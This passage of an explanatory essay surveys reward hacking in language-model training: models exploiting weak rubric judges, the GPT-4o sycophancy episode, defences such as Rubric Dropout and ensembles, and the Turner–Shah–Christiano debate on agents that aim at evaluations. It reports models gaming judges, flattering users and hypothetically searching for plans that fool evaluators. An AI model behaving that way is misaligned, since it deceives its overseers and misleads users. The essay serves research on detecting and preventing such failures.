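The main runs produced exploitation only on hard problems because of how the training method reinforces answers. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and training reinforces each one according to its advantage, which is the number of standard deviations it scores above the group's average. If a trick is the only accepted answer of the eight, its advantage is about 2.5. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.5. Training therefore reinforces a trick most strongly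 on problems the model can't solve honestly.

These results are strong evidence about which flaw comes first, because Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. They are weaker evidence about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training. Runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation within 300 steps, but they were short and the model was small.

### Satisfying the judge and satisfying the rubric

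Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI distinguished two ways a rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on scientific ones, each time with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and again with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the results against the same rubrics.

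At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and counted how many the whole panel rejected. The first and last columns of figures for the weak judge show how this share grew:

| Field | Weak judge, start of training | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

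So by the end, the model trained with the weak judge was mostly learning how to get undeserved credit. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, this model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gains by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training stopped. Larger language models showed the same pattern with the weak judge.

The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer hadn't stated, or accepted a claim that was only roughly on the right topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as much undeserved credit as the strong one, but both made the three kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions.

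Training with a stronger judge did not solve the problems with the rubrics. When the panel of three models used the medical rubrics, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

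The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing the facts a medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational. They also ran each set-up only once, and their reference is a panel of AI models, which could share errors with the training judges. But the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, so the overall pattern is probably real.

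### What defences achieve

A common defence is to combine the scores of several reward models in an ensemble. In the example with 1,000 candidates and normal errors, averaging four models with independent errors raises the winner's true value from 2.3 to about 2.9, compared with 3.2 for a perfect evaluator. If half of the error variance is common to all four models, the value is about 2.5, and if their errors are identical, averaging doesn't improve on a single model. Independence looks optimistic for AI judges, because the weak and strong judges at Scale AI were fooled in such similar ways.

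*Rubric Dropout* instead removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at every training step, so the model never has a fixed list to satisfy. In tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, this raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on difficult medical questions and 7% on research questions. It also narrowed the gap between that judge's scores and the training judge's. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. The gain is useful for a change that takes little effort, but the remaining criteria still mostly reward an answer for what it includes.

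Developers can also stop training early if they can tell when the real gains have ended, but the training judge's score keeps rising past that point. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then measure how likely the same model would be to write them without seeing the rubric. In all four runs, this measure rose and fell with the panel's scores, with correlations of at least 0.91, and peaked within 100 steps of them.

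Fixing a known flaw may only lead the model to exploit a different one. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick, and the model exploited another in all four. Their exposure measure had predicted the new trick in three of the four runs.

Fresh human labels are more general because people can judge new kinds of answer as the model begins to write them. In OpenAI and DeepMind's 2017 experiments with human comparisons, the researchers sometimes collected all the labels at the start. An agent trained this way to play Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless volleys. New comparisons would have included those volleys. Christiano's random consultations have the same advantage over a fixed training set, and the same limit, since people can correct only the errors they notice.

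### What GPT-4o's users liked

New labels can also confirm a bad target. OpenAI described the signal added in the April 2025 GPT-4o update as "based on" thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, without saying whether it consisted of raw ratings or came from a model trained on them. But OpenAI also explains that, during reinforcement learning, the language model writes new responses, which are scored using the reward signals. No user had seen those responses, so they had no user ratings. The signal was therefore probably a learned prediction, like Meta's model of heart reactions, though this is an inference.

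The reward models in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments failed because they stopped agreeing with the evaluator they imitated. GPT-4o's users, however, may really have liked the flattery. If so, the prediction of their feedback may have been quite accurate, and a larger ensemble of reward models or a million more thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have reproduced the same preference.

The problem also depended on how OpenAI combined its signals. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering reply 0.2 below an honest one, while the user signal scores it 0.5 above. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the user signal has more than about 29% of the total weight, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI had tested its changes individually, and they had looked beneficial.

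Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway because trial users liked it, and it had no test for sycophancy that might have supported the testers' doubts. It has since said that such doubts can block a launch. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with flattery only if people come to regret it.

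### An agent that aims at the evaluation

In these experiments, training produces outputs that exploit the evaluator's errors, even if the language model has no information that an evaluator exists. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the danger is much greater if developers succeed in building an agent whose main goal is a high evaluation. He separately claims that training on reward need not produce such an agent.

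Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school and can choose what the child will care about. One version of the child cares about working hard, while the other cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard, which he predicts using a mental model of her. At first the two behave alike. Then the second child notices that his model of her gives higher ratings to plans that involve the gym teacher, whom she has a crush on, so he spends less time working and more time near the gym. If he became superintelligent, he might find a meaningless string of symbols that makes the model return a rating of ten million. The first child has no reason to look for such a string, because finding it wouldn't involve any schoolwork.

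The second child never touches his real mother, so protecting her from tampering would not help. Turner says the same would be true of an agent that aimed for the rating Albert Einstein would have given its plan after some thought. The agent can't tamper with Einstein, who is dead, but if it searches enough plans, it will find one that exploits the flaws in its prediction of him. Making the goal simpler doesn't solve this either. An evaluator that checks whether an agent has planted some flowers can also be deceived by plans that have nothing to do with flowers. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would fail to train an evaluator that was secure against an agent of similar intelligence.

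The search makes this so dangerous. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend an afternoon and picks the one that sounds most fun is also using an evaluator, but five candidates are unlikely to include one that badly fools it. Turner concluded that developers should try to build agents that care about the thing itself, such as diamonds. He argued that such an agent's values needn't be perfect. It can make mistakes about what will produce diamonds, but if it can reflect on its own thinking, it will want to avoid ideas that would trick it, because being tricked leads to fewer diamonds.

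The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this moves the difficulty to an earlier stage. In any design, information about what is good has to come from people, and it can be distorted on its way into the agent. A developer who mistakes a picture of a diamond for a real one, and rewards the agent for it, may produce an agent that cares about pictures. A mother might likewise raise a child who values *challenging* work, takes harder and harder courses and fails them. An agent that cares about slightly the wrong thing will pursue it as hard as the other agent pursues evaluations. Shah also thought that an evaluator didn't have to be right about every conceivable plan, as long as the agent couldn't exploit its remaining errors.

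Other commenters were reluctant to give up searching for highly rated plans. One pointed out that this kind of planning is useful, that nobody has a safe substitute, and that people will probably build it anyway. Another said that a hypothetical evaluator with 5,000 years to consider a plan could spend nearly all of them improving its judgement, and could refuse to look at the plan if it was still unsure. Turner answered that an agent would find a way to exploit the procedure unless the whole of it was perfectly robust.

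### Whether approval-directed agents fit the description

Turner named approval-directed agents among the designs he thought researchers should abandon. In Christiano's design, the agent, Arthur, chooses the action with the highest predicted rating from a person, Hugh, which looks like a clear case of aiming at an evaluation. But Turner conceded that Arthur searches over single actions, and there are exponentially fewer of those than long plans. He expected little trouble if Arthur had only a few actions to choose from. If an action could be three paragraphs of English, he thought a clever Arthur would find text that exploited Hugh's weaknesses.

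Shah questioned whether the category was clear enough to support this conclusion. Turner had sketched a program for an agent that values diamonds. The agent repeatedly proposes changes to a plan and keeps those that its internal diamond evaluator scores higher. Shah asked why this agent wasn't aiming at its evaluator's output too. He wanted a definition that covered approval-directed agents, excluded Turner's design and still implied disaster.

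Turner admitted that he was somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line. His best answer was that training shapes which plans an agent thinks of. The diamond agent was rewarded for finding diamonds, so it thinks of plans about diamonds. An agent rewarded for high evaluations will think of plans such as studying how the evaluator works. Shah accepted much of this, but pointed out that the safety of either agent then depends on what training rewarded, which Turner's general argument had left out. They did not settle the matter. Shah seems right about the definition, but Turner's answer still identifies a real risk for Arthur, because a system trained to predict and obtain Hugh's approval would have every opportunity to learn Hugh's weaknesses.

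Christiano anticipated part of this problem when he suggested that approval should also govern Arthur's internal steps, so that Arthur never looks for Hugh's mistakes. The original essay on Arbital gives a small example from his own programming, a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he would choose, trained a model to predict his choice, and had the program ask him when it was unsure. The program would then pick a method because he would have picked it, without searching for whatever made the final result look best.

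Christiano's design has more in common with Turner's alternative than the dispute suggests. Both are meant to control which plans the agent considers, so that the evaluator never has to withstand a search through all possible plans. Turner relies on the agent's own values to steer it away from deceptive plans, while Christiano relies on predictions of Hugh. In *In defense of maximization*, also on Arbital, Christiano wrote that he had no credible, concrete scenario in which maximising approval was especially harmful, but that he would still be more comfortable with a system that didn't use its ingenuity to exploit its users.

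Developers use neither design when they train language models against judges and rubrics. They score the finished answer and reinforce whatever computation produced it. Christiano warned in 2014 that a search which judges agents only by their behaviour would give developers very little control over how those agents think. An agent that earned the most approval in tests might also not seek approval elsewhere. To apply his suggestion, developers would need to judge the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its answers, and the model judging those steps would make errors that the trained model could learn to exploit.
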